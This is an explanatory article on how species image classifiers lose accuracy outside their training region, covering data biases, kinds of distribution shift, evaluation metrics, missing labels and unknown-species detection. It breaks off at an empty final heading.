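# Geographic distribution shift in species image classifiers, and how to measure the accuracy lost outside the training region

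## Regional training data, worldwide use and the gap between them

*WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) trained an image classifier on photographs of African savanna animals. The classifier identified the species correctly in about 85% of test photographs from the same collection, but in 16% of photographs from the southwestern United States.

A species image classifier is a program that names the species of an animal, plant or fungus in a photograph. Ecologists use classifiers to sort large collections of wildlife pictures, and hikers and gardeners use them in phone apps. A large share of the labelled photographs available for training comes from a handful of countries, but people use the classifiers almost anywhere. Species, backgrounds and cameras differ from place to place, so a classifier that works well in one region may do much worse in another. The mismatch between the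 training photographs and those from a new region is called geographic distribution shift.

### From a photograph to a species name

A photograph reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, which record the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable coefficients called weights, reduces this grid to one score per species. The list of species that the program can output is its label set, and in an ordinary classifier the developer fixes it before training. If the label set holds K species with scores s_1 to s_K, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

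p_k = exp(s_k) / [exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K)]

Suppose the labels are zebra, wildebeest and impala, and a photograph gets scores of 3, 1 and 0 for them. The probabilities are then 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the program outputs "zebra". The probabilities sum to one (apart from rounding) whatever the photograph shows, so a picture of a coyote is also labelled as a zebra, a wildebeest or an impala.

The classifier in the African test builds on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Its scores instead measure how closely the photograph matches a written description of each species, so a user can swap in a new list of species without retraining. The scores then go through the same softmax step.

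Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the correct species, usually by minimising the average of −log p_y over the training photographs, where y is the correct species. Unless the developer reweights the photographs, each one counts equally in that average, so a species with 10,000 photographs counts a hundred times as much as a species with 100.

Developers normally divide their labelled photographs into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's weights, and the validation set to choose between versions of the model and decide when to stop training. They hold out the test set from both steps and usually publish the model's accuracy on it. Santamaria and colleagues split 340,972 images in 46 classes from Snapshot Serengeti, an African collection, into 230,971 for training, 24,059 for validation and 85,942 for testing.

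Much larger systems follow the same routine. iNaturalist, a platform where volunteers post photographs of wild organisms, trains a classifier on its own data. A 2024 release note, iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!*, gives an average accuracy of 90.7% for a label set of 94,758 taxa (species and other taxonomic groups). The test used 1,000 random observations from each group of organisms, none of them used in training. This average estimates how often the model is right on new photographs collected in the same way as the training photographs, so a user in a country with few photographs needs a separate estimate.

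### Where the photographs come from

Species images come mainly from volunteers, museums and camera traps, which are unattended cameras that photograph passing animals. Many pass through the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international database that pools species records from museums, research groups and volunteer platforms. For *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) built a training set of 214 million images, most of them from GBIF. The GBIF part contained 151 million volunteer photographs, 51.8 million images of museum specimens and only about 618,000 camera-trap pictures.

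Camera-trap researchers often rely on image collections that cover few places. The widely used iWildCam collection, for example, contains images from 552 camera locations in 12 countries, according to *Efficient Mixture of Geographical Species for On Device Wildlife Monitoring* (2025).

Volunteers supply both the pictures and the labels on iNaturalist. Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues describe the procedure in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*. A user uploads a photograph with a date and a location, and other users suggest identifications. The observation can become "Research Grade" once it has at least two identifications and more than two-thirds of them agree. Every week iNaturalist exports the Research Grade observations with suitable licences to GBIF. Nobody has to pass a test to identify other people's pictures, and experts' votes carry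 no extra weight. In an accuracy experiment that iNaturalist ran, 1% of Research Grade observations had the wrong name and another 8% were uncertain. Identifications are less accurate for difficult groups. Kozak, Erkinaro and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Data Collection Approaches for Citizen Science in Biodiversity Research*, cite work on lichens in which only about 30% to 59% of species had correct identifications. These errors enter the test set as well as the training set, and they make any accuracy measured on the test set less reliable.

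Volunteers' species observations are unevenly distributed across the world. *iNaturalist accelerates biodiversity research* (Mason, Mesaglio and colleagues, 2025) puts North America's share of iNaturalist observations at 55.9%. Observation.org, another large volunteer platform, gets 97% of its observations from Europe. Training sets are similarly uneven. Maps in *INQUIRE* (2024) show that iNat24, which contains 4.8 million iNaturalist images of 9,959 species, leans towards North America, Europe and parts of Australasia.

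GBIF as a whole has a similar tilt. Hughes, Demirel and colleagues, in *Understanding the adequacy and representativeness of species distribution data*, counted 3.13 billion records in July 2025. GBIF's *Activity report United States of America* (2025) lists about 1.1 billion for the United States alone, roughly a third of the world total. But 933 million of those are bird sightings from the platform eBird, and without eBird the American share falls to about a tenth (this is approximate, because the two counts are six months apart). An eBird sighting need not include a photograph, so record counts are a rough guide to where training images come from.

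Counts for single groups of organisms exclude the many bird records but still show heavy clustering. The United States supplies 26% of GBIF's reptile records but has under 5% of the described reptile species. The United Kingdom supplies 26% of the insect records, and Hughes and colleagues trace 72% of those to three recording programmes for moths and butterflies, so these programmes account for nearly a fifth of all GBIF insect records. For bees, hoverflies and butterflies, *Investigating the Spatial Biases and Temporal Trends in Insect Pollinator Occurrence Data* lists the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Sweden as the main sources.

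Records are unevenly distributed partly because of where volunteers live. *Quantifying online citizen science* reports that 51% of iNaturalist's participants are in the United States and 20% are in Europe, and that language affects participation as well as geography. Access also matters, since records are denser near major roads. National effort can increase coverage within a decade. On a grid of 5 km cells, South Korea had GBIF records from 26% of its area in 2015 and from almost all of it in 2025, while Libya remained below 5%.

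Natural variation cannot explain all of this. In *DivShift*, Sierra, Gillespie and colleagues (2024) studied volunteers' plant photographs from western North America and found that the density of observations changes sharply at the border between Arizona and Sonora, although the ecosystems on both sides are similar. Density also varies within one rich country, the United States, with 6.22 observations per square kilometre in California and 0.01 in Alaska. More than 90% of the images come from land that people have heavily modified, which makes up only about 37% of the area.

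Kozak and colleagues interpret the causes differently. Across countries, they find that the number of iNaturalist observations correlates strongly with the number of species (r above 0.7), moderately with land area and tourist arrivals, and only weakly with income or human development. This is a good reason not to attribute everything to wealth. However, the finding rests on national totals, and large countries tend to have more species, land and visitors. Pairwise correlations cannot separate these influences. A country may also rank high in total observations but have few photographs per species, which is the number that matters for training a classifier.

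### Source region, target region and the kinds of shift

The source region is where the training images come from. The target region is one where people use the model but which supplied few or no training images. Either may be a continent, a country or a single park.

Each photograph x has a correct species y. The source distribution P_S(x,y) gives the probability of drawing photograph x with species y from the source region, and the target distribution P_T(x,y) gives the corresponding probability for the target region. Distribution shift is any difference between P_S(x,y) and P_T(x,y).

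The regional training data and the images classified in worldwide use are both photographs, which are a biased sample of nature. Sierra and colleagues build their method on the observation that two datasets can follow different distributions even where the underlying plant life is the same, because different people chose what to photograph. A desert shrub that grows equally often on both sides of a border may be common in one country's pictures and rare in the other's.

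A joint distribution can be split in two ways, and each helps to pin down a kind of shift:

P(x,y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of images, while P(y|x), the correct label for a given image, stays the same. For example, a photo of a red fox on snow in Finland looks very different from one of a red fox on a pavement in London, but the correct label for both is "red fox".

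Label shift is a change in how often each species appears, P(y), while how each species looks in photographs, P(x|y), stays the same. Coyotes might make up 5% of the pictures in one county and 40% in the next, but look the same in both.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so the most likely label for the same image can differ between regions. A photograph of a plain black crow most likely shows an American crow if it was taken in Ohio and a carrion crow if it was taken in France.

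These categories overlap more than the neat definitions suggest. If the two crows look the same in photographs everywhere and only their frequencies differ, the crow example is also label shift, of an extreme kind. Bayes' rule gives the connection. When P(x|y) is constant,

P_T(y|x) is proportional to P_S(y|x) × P_T(y) / P_S(y)

If two similar species, A and B, are equally common in the source region, a blurred photograph taken there might have a 0.6 probability of showing A and a 0.4 probability of showing B. If B is nine times as common as A in the target region, the probabilities for the same photograph there are 0.14 and 0.86. A classifier that has learned the source region perfectly still predicts A, and in the target region it is wrong about six times out of seven on photographs like this one.

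Naming differences alone can also cause concept shift. iNaturalist's curators mostly follow global authorities on species names, but Callaghan and colleagues note that curators may adopt a regional treatment that differs. If experts in one region recognise two species where experts in another recognise one, identical photographs carry different labels.

### Measuring the gap

Source accuracy is the share of held-out images from the source region that the model labels correctly. Target accuracy is the same share for images from the target region. An image of a species outside the label set counts as an error unless stated otherwise. The geographic gap is source accuracy minus target accuracy, in percentage points. For the African classifier, it is 84.8 − 16.2 = 68.6 points. The gap can be negative if the target region's photographs are easier to classify.

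"Share of images" hides a choice. Per-image accuracy pools all the test photographs, so common species dominate. Per-species accuracy first works out the accuracy for each species and then averages those figures, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. If a_y is the accuracy on species y, and the test covers K species, then

per-image accuracy = sum over species of P(y) × a_y

per-species accuracy = (1/K) × sum over species of a_y

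The frequency P(y) appears only in the per-image formula. In a hypothetical example, a classifier for deer and foxes is right on 95% of deer pictures and 20% of fox pictures in both regions. The source region's test set has 900 deer and 100 foxes, and the target region's has 100 deer and 900 foxes.

| Test set | Deer labelled correctly | Foxes labelled correctly | Per-image accuracy | Per-species accuracy | Macro F1 |
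|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source region | 855 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 87.5% | 57.5% | 0.59 |
| Target region | 95 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 27.5% | 57.5% | 0.27 |

The geographic gap is 60 points in per-image accuracy and zero in per-species accuracy, and both figures are correct. The classifier is no worse at recognising either animal in the target region, but a ranger there would have to correct nearly three-quarters of its labels.

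The last column gives macro F1, a common measure in camera-trap research. The F1 score of a species combines recall, the share of its pictures that the model finds, with precision, the share of the model's answers for that species that are right. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over all species. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for distribution shift, uses it as the main score for camera-trap images to capture performance on rare species. Macro F1 resembles per-species accuracy, but the two diverge under label shift. In the example, recall does not change. Precision for deer falls sharply because 720 foxes misread as deer now outnumber the 95 real deer, and this cuts macro F1 by more than half.

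Per-species accuracy has weaknesses of its own. If a species has only five test pictures, one mistake changes its score by 20 points. The average may also cover different species in the two regions, as in the opening case, where the African test set has 46 classes and the American one has 16. It can then differ between regions even if the model is equally accurate in both on every species they share.

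## What differs between photographs from two regions

Photographs from a new region differ from the training photographs in several ways at once. The species occur in different proportions, and some of them look different. Some photographs show species that resemble those in the training set but were not included in it. The habitat in the background also changes, and different people take the pictures with different cameras. More training photographs can remove only some of the resulting errors.

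### The mix of species

For two species A and B, the effect of label shift is easiest to see if one writes Bayes' rule as odds:

P(A|x) / P(B|x) = [P(x|A) / P(x|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The first ratio on the right measures how much better photograph x fits A than B. The second compares how common the two species are.

Label shift causes more errors when the imbalance in the source region is the reverse of that in the target region. Suppose A is nine times as common as B in the source region, and a blurred photograph favours B by 3 to 1. The odds for A are then 1/3 × 9 = 3, so 75% of such photographs there show A. In the target region B is nine times as common as A, so the odds for A fall to 1/3 × 1/9 = 1/27, and about 96% of such photographs show B. A model that keeps the source frequencies still predicts A, so it is wrong on that 96%.

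Label shift causes far fewer errors on clear photographs. With the source frequencies, the model answers B only if the picture favours B by more than 9 to 1. In the target region, it should answer B unless the picture favours A by more than 9 to 1. The model gives the less likely answer for every picture between these two thresholds and the more likely one for pictures outside them. Most errors from label shift therefore occur among species that are hard to tell apart. A user who knows the local frequencies can put them into the formula in place of the source frequencies, which is the principle behind correcting predictions by location.

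### The appearance of a species

A classifier learns a species from the forms shown in its training photographs. In Britain, for example, the subspecies of the white wagtail has a black back, while on the European mainland the same species has a grey one. A model trained on British photographs may rely on the black back to identify the species and give a mainland bird a low score.

Seasonal changes in coat or plumage can also make a species look different in two regions. Stoats turn white in winter in the north of their range but stay brown in milder areas. The dunlin, a small wading bird, has a black belly on its northern breeding grounds and is plain grey and white on the coasts where it spends the winter. A collection from the breeding grounds may hold thousands of dunlin photographs but hardly any of birds in winter plumage.

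Regions can also differ in which life stages of a species a photographer can find. Monarch caterpillars feed on milkweed across the United States in summer. In the Mexican mountain forests where many monarchs spend the winter, there are only adults, hanging from the trees in dense clusters.

Photographs of domestic animals also differ between regions. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) asked annotators how household photographs from around the world differ from typical pictures of the same thing. Chickens were among the classes that varied most between regions. For Asia and Europe, the main differences were partial views, colour and shape. The differences in colour and shape probably reflect different breeds, while partial views depend on where the photographer stood.

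### Look-alike species that never meet in the source region

Training strengthens any feature that separates the species in the training set, whether or not a biologist would use it. The black-capped chickadee of the northern United States and the Carolina chickadee of the southeast look very similar. If the training photographs of the first come from New England and those of the second from Georgia, snow or conifers in the background separate the two species well, and the model can classify them without learning much about the fine details of the wing feathers. In Ohio, where both species live, the background no longer helps, and telling them apart depends on those details.

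Image models struggle to tell closely related species apart even without a change of region. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *African or European Swallow?*, tested 12 vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Each question offered the right name and the three wrong names that a CLIP model rated as most similar to the picture. The models chose correctly for 31% to 48% of animal pictures and 30% to 41% of plant pictures, where guessing would give 25%. On pictures of 40 everyday objects, they reached 75% to 90%. These are fairly small models from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are dated. The gap between species and objects still matters because much of the evidence on regional differences comes from everyday objects.

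### Backgrounds and habitat

Ordinary training photographs don't mark which pixels belong to the animal, so a classifier can also learn from the background. If most training pictures of mountain goats show bare rock, grey rock raises the score for "mountain goat". This improves accuracy in the source region, where the link between goats and rock holds. In a region where it doesn't, the classifier is more likely to miss a goat in a meadow or mistake a sheep on a cliff for a goat. Fixed camera traps are an extreme case, since each camera photographs the same background thousands of times.

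### Cameras and photographers

If one region's photographs come mainly from volunteers and another's from camera traps, the images differ even where the wildlife is identical. A volunteer with a long lens waits until a bird fills the frame, while a camera trap records whatever part of an animal passes in front of it, often at night in grey infrared light.

The way photographs are collected can strongly affect how they look. In *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid people around the world to photograph everyday objects, and compared the results with GeoYFCC, a collection of photographs from the web. A simple classifier could tell which collection a photograph came from 96.3% of the time. Part of this accuracy may come from differences in the objects and regions each collection covers, but the two collections still differed clearly when the researchers plotted photographs of the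 same object from the same region.

Image resolution seems to matter less than light and viewpoint. Gustafson and colleagues found almost no correlation between resolution and accuracy (below 0.05). Dark lighting and partly hidden objects, however, were among the features most associated with errors in poorer homes. Their pictures all show household items, so the result may not hold for a small animal far from a camera trap.

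### GeoNet's division into context, design and prior

Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, turned several of these differences into a formula. They treat an image x as a foreground f, the object itself, and a background b, everything else. For a category y, the rules of probability give

P(x,y) = P(b,f|y) × P(y) = P(b|y) × P(f|b,y) × P(y)

They then assume that, within a category, the foreground does not depend on the background. This simplifies the formula to

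P(x,y) = P(b|y) × P(f|y) × P(y)

The three factors are context, design and prior. Context shift is a change in P(b|y), the distribution of backgrounds for a given class, such as the same deer in forest and in scrub. Design shift is a change in P(f|y), the distribution of the object's appearance, which for wildlife varies with subspecies, season and life stage. Prior shift is a change in P(y), the class frequencies, as in label shift. The camera is not a separate factor because a new camera alters both the foreground and the background.

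The formula also explains how a classifier can go wrong in more than one way on the same picture. For two species, the odds become a product of three ratios:

P(A|x) / P(B|x) = [P(b|A) / P(b|B)] × [P(f|A) / P(f|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

In an invented example with the same two chickadees, the species are equally common, and a snowy background in the training photographs favours the black-capped chickadee by 20 to 1. The bird's own appearance favours the Carolina chickadee by 4 to 1, so the model answers "black-capped" with odds of 5 to 1. If both species are equally likely to appear against snow in Ohio, the odds there are 4 to 1 for the Carolina chickadee, and the model's answer is probably wrong.

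The assumption that a wild animal's appearance and background are independent is doubtful. A white stoat usually stands on snow and a brown one on grass, so a calculation that treats fur and background as independent counts some of the same evidence twice.

Kalluri and colleagues reject pure label shift as a model of geographic change because backgrounds and designs differ between regions within a single category. They measured these differences using geotagged photographs, mostly from Flickr, of 600 object categories (including animals) and 205 kinds of place. They trained ResNet-50 networks on pictures from either the United States or Asia and tested each network on both regions.

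| Training images | Test images | Accuracy on objects | Accuracy on places |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| United States | Asia | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| Asia | Asia | 60.4% | 49.6% |
| Asia | United States | 40.4% | 21.0% |

For the network trained on American pictures, the geographic gap is 19.4 points on objects and 20.1 on places. The Asian object pictures are not harder in themselves, since a network trained on Asian pictures gets 60.4% of them right. For places, it seems that either the Asian pictures are harder or the Asian training data is worse. Kalluri and colleagues took the labels for the Asian training pictures of places from users' tags, which contain more mistakes than labels that people have checked.

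A smaller version of the dataset controls for category frequency by including about 200 to 300 images in each category. It keeps about three-quarters of the categories. On this version, the accuracy gap shrank to 15.4 points on objects and 12.9 on places. Most of the loss therefore remains when the categories are about equally common, so label shift alone cannot explain it.

The gap between American and Asian pictures narrowed by 4 points on objects and 7 on places, but these differences do not isolate the effect of prior shift. On objects, the gap narrowed mainly because accuracy on American pictures fell from 56.4% to 52.7%, while accuracy on Asian pictures hardly changed (37.0% to 37.3%). On places, accuracy on Asian pictures rose from 36.3% to 42.6%. The smaller version also differs from the original in its categories and training images, so separating the causes of a measured gap requires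 a test designed to do so.

Kalluri and colleagues also compared the losses across nine groups of objects. Accuracy fell least for food, such as bottled water and ice cream. It fell for equipment and other manufactured objects because their designs differ between regions. It also dropped significantly for animals, which they attribute to habitat and weather because the animals themselves look much the same in both regions. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by placing the same animals on different backgrounds. Some of the animal pictures may also come from zoos.

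The animal result probably understates the problem for a species classifier, because every category needed at least 20 images from each region. This requirement excluded animals such as the bald eagle and the Bengal tiger.

### Household objects as a test of appearance

Appearance alone is difficult to study with wildlife because the species also change from region to region. Household objects allow a cleaner comparison because people everywhere own soap, chairs and cooking pots.

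*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested five commercial systems, from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and one network trained on public data. The test photographs showed 117 kinds of object and came from Dollar Street, a collection from 264 homes in 54 countries that records each household's income. A system was counted as correct on a photograph if human judges found the right object among its first five answers. Average accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower for photographs from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those from the United States.

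The errors seem to depend partly on the background. All six systems misidentified soap in a home in Nepal as food, while several associated a British picture of soap with sinks, toilets or dispensers. The systems also had trouble recognizing toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom, where the usual background was missing. So even comparing pictures of household objects does not completely separate the effect of an object's appearance from that of its background.

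Some labels cause another difficulty because they describe how an object is used. DeVries and colleagues note that "refrigerator" may refer to pots that a poorer household uses to keep things cool. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed". A model that answers "mat" is marked wrong even though it has recognised the object.

Gustafson and colleagues checked whether such labels reflect regional opinion. Their annotators disputed the label of 18.1% of the images they examined. In a second round on the disputed images, raters from the photograph's region rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and outsiders 46.8%. Local knowledge therefore made little difference, but doubtful labels could still be concentrated in photographs from poorer homes.

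GeoDE avoids several of these problems. Ramaswamy and colleagues commissioned 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object from more than 4,500 people in six regions. They collected roughly equal numbers for each object in each region, which largely removes prior shift. Every picture had to be new and well lit, with one unobstructed object filling at least a quarter of the frame, which limits differences between photographers. The researchers left out wild animals that do not live in all regions, such as gnus and camels. They also chose objects likely to look different around the world, so GeoDE exaggerates how much an average object differs between regions.

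The table shows accuracy by region for two models that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested in 2023 and for a more recent model, a version of CLIP's successor SigLIP. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained the recent model on 100 billion pairs of pictures and text from the web (*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, 2025). "Americas" means Central and South America.

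| Region | Network trained on ImageNet pictures | CLIP | SigLIP, 100 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 69.9% | 85.8% | 96.3% |
| Americas | 68.6% | 84.4% | 95.1% |
| West Asia | 69.4% | 84.0% | 95.8% |
| Southeast Asia | 67.3% | 81.9% | 95.2% |
| East Asia | 63.3% | 79.9% | 95.3% |
| Africa | 62.7% | 78.7% | 93.6% |
| Highest minus lowest | 7.2 points | 7.1 points | 2.7 points |

Some individual objects have large regional differences that these averages don't show. CLIP recognised over 88% of European fences but about 60% of those in Africa and Southeast Asia. For stoves, it scored 95% in the Americas and 67% in East Asia.

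CLIP's accuracy would vary somewhat between any six groups of pictures by chance. To allow for this, Ramaswamy and colleagues randomly divided each object's pictures into six groups 500 times and recorded CLIP's accuracy on each group. This gave a range that would contain 95% of the results if region made no difference. For 31 of the 40 objects, the accuracy for at least one real region fell outside that range.

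Luck could explain part of that number, because each object has six chances to fall outside. If the six regions were independent, about 10 of the 40 objects would do so by luck. Ramaswamy and colleagues also applied a stricter test with 99.9% ranges, to allow for the number of objects, and 21 objects still fell outside, when luck would explain fewer than one. The regional differences are therefore real for at least half of the objects, though a few contributors with unusual pictures could account for some of those differences.

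Newer models have narrower gaps on GeoDE, but the regions rank in a similar order. All 12 vision-language models that Geigle and colleagues tested were least accurate on pictures from Africa, scoring 3 to 7 points lower than on pictures from Europe. The largest models in *SigLIP 2* (2025) reach over 95% accuracy on GeoDE as a whole.

On Dollar Street, models still recognise far fewer objects in poor homes than in rich ones. The 100-billion-image model recognised 66.1% of objects in the richest homes and 34.1% in the poorest, a gap of 32 points. In *SigLIP 2*, the gap is between 28 and 33 points for every model, at most 1.6 points narrower than for the original SigLIP model of the same size. *DINOv3* (2025), whose model was trained on pictures without captions, reports a drop of 23% from the highest to the lowest income group and a relative difference of over 14% between Europe and Africa.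 It puts the difference between Europe and Africa at just over 17% for the previous version, while *DINOv2* (2023) reported 25.7%. The testing method evidently affects such figures, so comparisons are safest within a single paper.

GeoDE and Dollar Street lead to such different conclusions partly because their contents differ. GeoDE's contributors needed a phone with a particular app and followed detailed instructions. Dollar Street includes very poor homes, dark rooms and labels that describe uses. Its gap is also measured between income levels rather than regions, although income and region overlap.

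Gustafson and colleagues looked for the visual differences behind the Dollar Street gap. Annotators compared each picture with three typical pictures of the same object and ticked the features that set it apart. For each feature, the researchers then calculated an error ratio:

[P(feature | model error) − P(feature)] / P(feature)

A positive ratio means that the feature is more common among the model's mistakes than among all pictures. In poorer homes, texture, dark lighting and partly hidden objects were most strongly associated with errors. Annotators marked an unusual texture in 10.2% of pictures from low-income homes and 2.0% from high-income homes. These comparisons are partly circular, because the "typical" pictures were ones that an image classifier had identified correctly with high confidence. But there is also some evidence that texture causes errors, since a model trained to rely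 less on it did 4.1% better on the low-income pictures with unusual textures.

### What more training images can and cannot remove

Adding photographs helps most when they show what the training set lacks. Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced 29,820 of their 38,353 training images from ImageNet, a standard collection of web pictures, with the same number of GeoDE photographs. Average accuracy on separate GeoDE test pictures rose from 66.9% to 87.8%, and the gap between the best and worst regions halved to 3.6 points. Much of the gain came from matching GeoDE's style of photography, since accuracy rose by 20 points even in Europe. On Dollar Street, which has a different style, average accuracy over 13 kinds of object rose from 60% to 69%, although it fell for dustbins and stoves.

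Adding more images with the same geographic mix has a weaker effect. Wang and colleagues compared models trained on 1, 10 and 100 billion web images. The smaller sets were random samples of the largest, so all three had about the same mix of countries and homes. For the largest model, training on 100 billion images instead of 1 billion reduced the GeoDE gap from 3.6 to 2.7 points, but the Dollar Street gap stayed at 32 points.

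This suggests that photographs from the target region help a species classifier more than extra photographs from the source region. They can include plumages, seasons, life stages, habitats and camera angles missing from the source photographs. Training on them can also make the model learn the details that separate two look-alikes, if those details are visible.

More photographs will not help where the details are not visible. In the Bayes example, a quarter of the blurred photographs in the source region show B, and even a perfect model would label every blurred photograph there as A. Only a better picture or outside information, such as the location, can reduce this error. Adding target photographs moves the mix of species in the training set towards that of the target region, but a single mix cannot suit two regions with opposite species frequencies. Wrong or disputed names in the test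 set continue to count as errors until someone corrects them. If a species is missing from the label set, the developer has to add a label before any photograph of it can help.

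## Species the model has no label for

Softmax leaves no room for the answer "none of these", so a classifier with labels only for zebra, wildebeest and impala has to give a coyote one of those names. It can do so with high confidence. Suppose the coyote scores −2 for zebra, −6 for wildebeest and −7 for impala, so it fits all three labels badly. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, and zebra is well ahead of the other two. The probability of "zebra" is

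exp(−2) / [exp(−2) + exp(−6) + exp(−7)] = 0.98

The real zebra in the earlier example, with scores of 3, 1 and 0, got only 0.84.

Each of these probabilities rests on the assumption that the photograph shows one of the listed species. An expert might think there is a 90% chance that an animal is not on the list, a 9.5% chance that it is species A and a 0.5% chance that it is some other listed species. A classifier that agrees with the expert about the relative odds of the listed species will report A with 95% confidence (0.095 out of 0.1).

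### Why labels are missing

*Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason a species may be missing from a label set: it may have no scientific name yet. The paper cites an estimate that 86% of land species and 91% of marine species are undescribed. Other species were described too recently to appear in existing models and reference works. Kyoseva (2026), in *New study maps where AI species identification fails*, mentions *Coendou vossi*, a porcupine found in Colombia and recognised as a species only in 2025. An AI model gave it an older name that still circulates in public sources.

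Other species have a name but few usable photographs. Zoologists have known the armadillo *Cabassous centralis* for decades, but few verified pictures of it are public. Chen and colleagues started with 46,983 accepted moth species in GBIF. They discarded duplicates, pictures with unsuitable licences, and pictures of caterpillars and other young stages. They then dropped every species with fewer than five remaining pictures, which left 28,388 species.

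Developers also leave out well-documented species when they train on a regional checklist. A classifier for African forest animals may have no label for a goat, although photographs of goats are easy to find. The developer can add these species using existing photographs. Adding a species without photographs requires fieldwork or museum specimens, and if the species is undescribed, a taxonomist must describe it first.

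The Catalogue of Life, a global checklist, held over 2 million described species in January 2025. According to Chen and colleagues, 65% of them, or about 1.3 million, had a record in GBIF, but a record need not include a picture. The closest figure for photographed species comes from iNaturalist's homepage, which lists over 550,000 documented species, nearly all from photographs.

Label sets vary widely in size. iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026) reports that the platform's January model covers 112,613 taxa, 19% more than the 94,758 of autumn 2024. An update in May added over 1,300 more (iNaturalist, 2026). A taxon enters the model once it has around 100 photographs and 60 observations. In *BioCLIP*, Stevens, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a CLIP-style model on over 450,000 taxonomic labels, and its successor, BioCLIP 2, has about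 950,000. SpeciesNet, Google's classifier for camera traps, has about 2,000 labels, some for groups such as the cat family.

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Described species | over 2 million |
| Described species with a GBIF record | about 1.3 million |
| Species documented on iNaturalist | over 550,000 |
| Labels in BioCLIP 2 | about 950,000 |
| Labels in iNaturalist's model, January 2026 | 112,613 |
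| Labels in SpeciesNet | about 2,000 |

iNaturalist's model therefore has labels for at most a fifth of the species on its own platform. BioCLIP 2 has more labels than iNaturalist has species, partly because its training set includes millions of museum specimens.

A model can misidentify a species even when it has a label for it. Chen and colleagues tested the original BioCLIP on moth species from its training data. It named 24% of the pictures correctly in northeastern North America, 38% in western Europe and 56% in Central America. Much smaller networks they had trained on each region's moths scored 90%, 89% and 79% on the same species.

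### Label coverage

The effect of missing species on accuracy depends on how often they turn up. Suppose a forest has 200 moth species, and a classifier has labels for the 50 most common. Those 50 might supply 550 of every 1,000 photographs. The classifier then covers 25% of the species, but its label coverage c, the share of observations whose species is in the label set, is 0.55.

Let a be the accuracy on target photographs of covered species. A photograph of any other species always gets a wrong name, so

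target accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × 0 = c × a

With c = 0.55 and a = 75%, target accuracy is 41%. Even a perfect classifier could not exceed 55% with these labels. To calculate per-species accuracy, replace c with the share of species covered. If accuracy averages 75% over the 50 covered species, it averages 19% over all 200.

The formula also divides the geographic gap into two parts. If S is source accuracy, and every source species has a label, then

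S − c × a = (S − a) + (1 − c) × a

With S = 90%, the gap is about 49 points. Of these, 15 come from lower accuracy on species the model has labels for. The other 34 or so come from missing labels, and better recognition of the labelled species will not remove them.

### Flagging unknown species

In open-set recognition, a model identifies the species it was trained on and flags pictures of any other. The simplest method uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the model's top answer. The user sets a threshold, such as 0.7, and the program marks every picture below it as unknown. This method would not flag the coyote, because its score of 0.98 is above the threshold.

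Flagging reduces the number of wrong names, but it cannot raise target accuracy as defined above, because a flag is not a species name. With c = 0.55, an ordinary classifier gives wrong names to 4,500 of every 10,000 photographs because it has no label for their species. A detector that catches 80% of these photographs prevents 3,600 false records.

Raising the threshold flags more pictures of unknown species, but also more pictures of known ones. Researchers usually summarise this trade-off with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of unknown-species pictures flagged against the share of known-species pictures flagged, at every possible threshold. The AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen picture of an unknown species as more likely to be unknown than a randomly chosen picture of a known one.

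For example, if three pictures of known species have top probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and two pictures of unknown species have 0.70 and 0.50, there are six ways to pair an unknown species with a known one. The unknown species has the lower probability in five of those pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83 on the percentage scale that most papers use. Guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100.

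Because AUROC compares one unknown picture with one known picture, it does not depend on how rare unknown species are. The number of false alarms does. If a detector flags a share t of the unknown pictures and a share f of the known ones, then

share of flags that are right = (1 − c) × t / [(1 − c) × t + c × f]

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, report an AUROC of 96.1 for their detector on moth photographs from Panama. If their error measure has its usual definition, the detector flags 16.1% of photographs of known species when the threshold is set to catch 95% of photographs of unknown species. The table applies these rates to 10,000 photographs.

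| Label coverage | Unknown pictures flagged | Known pictures flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95 of 100 | 1,594 of 9,900 | 6% |
| 0.55 | 4,275 of 4,500 | 886 of 5,500 | 83% |

The same detector is useful in a region with many species missing from the label set, but where few are missing, its false alarms can outnumber its real finds. A stricter threshold reduces this problem but may not remove it. With c = 0.99, flagging 5% of the pictures of known species still produces 495 false alarms per 10,000 pictures, against at most 100 real finds.

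Tan and colleagues' results reflect this. They had only 197 pictures of unknown species, apparently alongside 18,163 of known ones. Although the AUROC was 96.1, about 39% of the flags were right, averaged over the possible thresholds. Random flagging would be right about 1% of the time.

### Open-Insect

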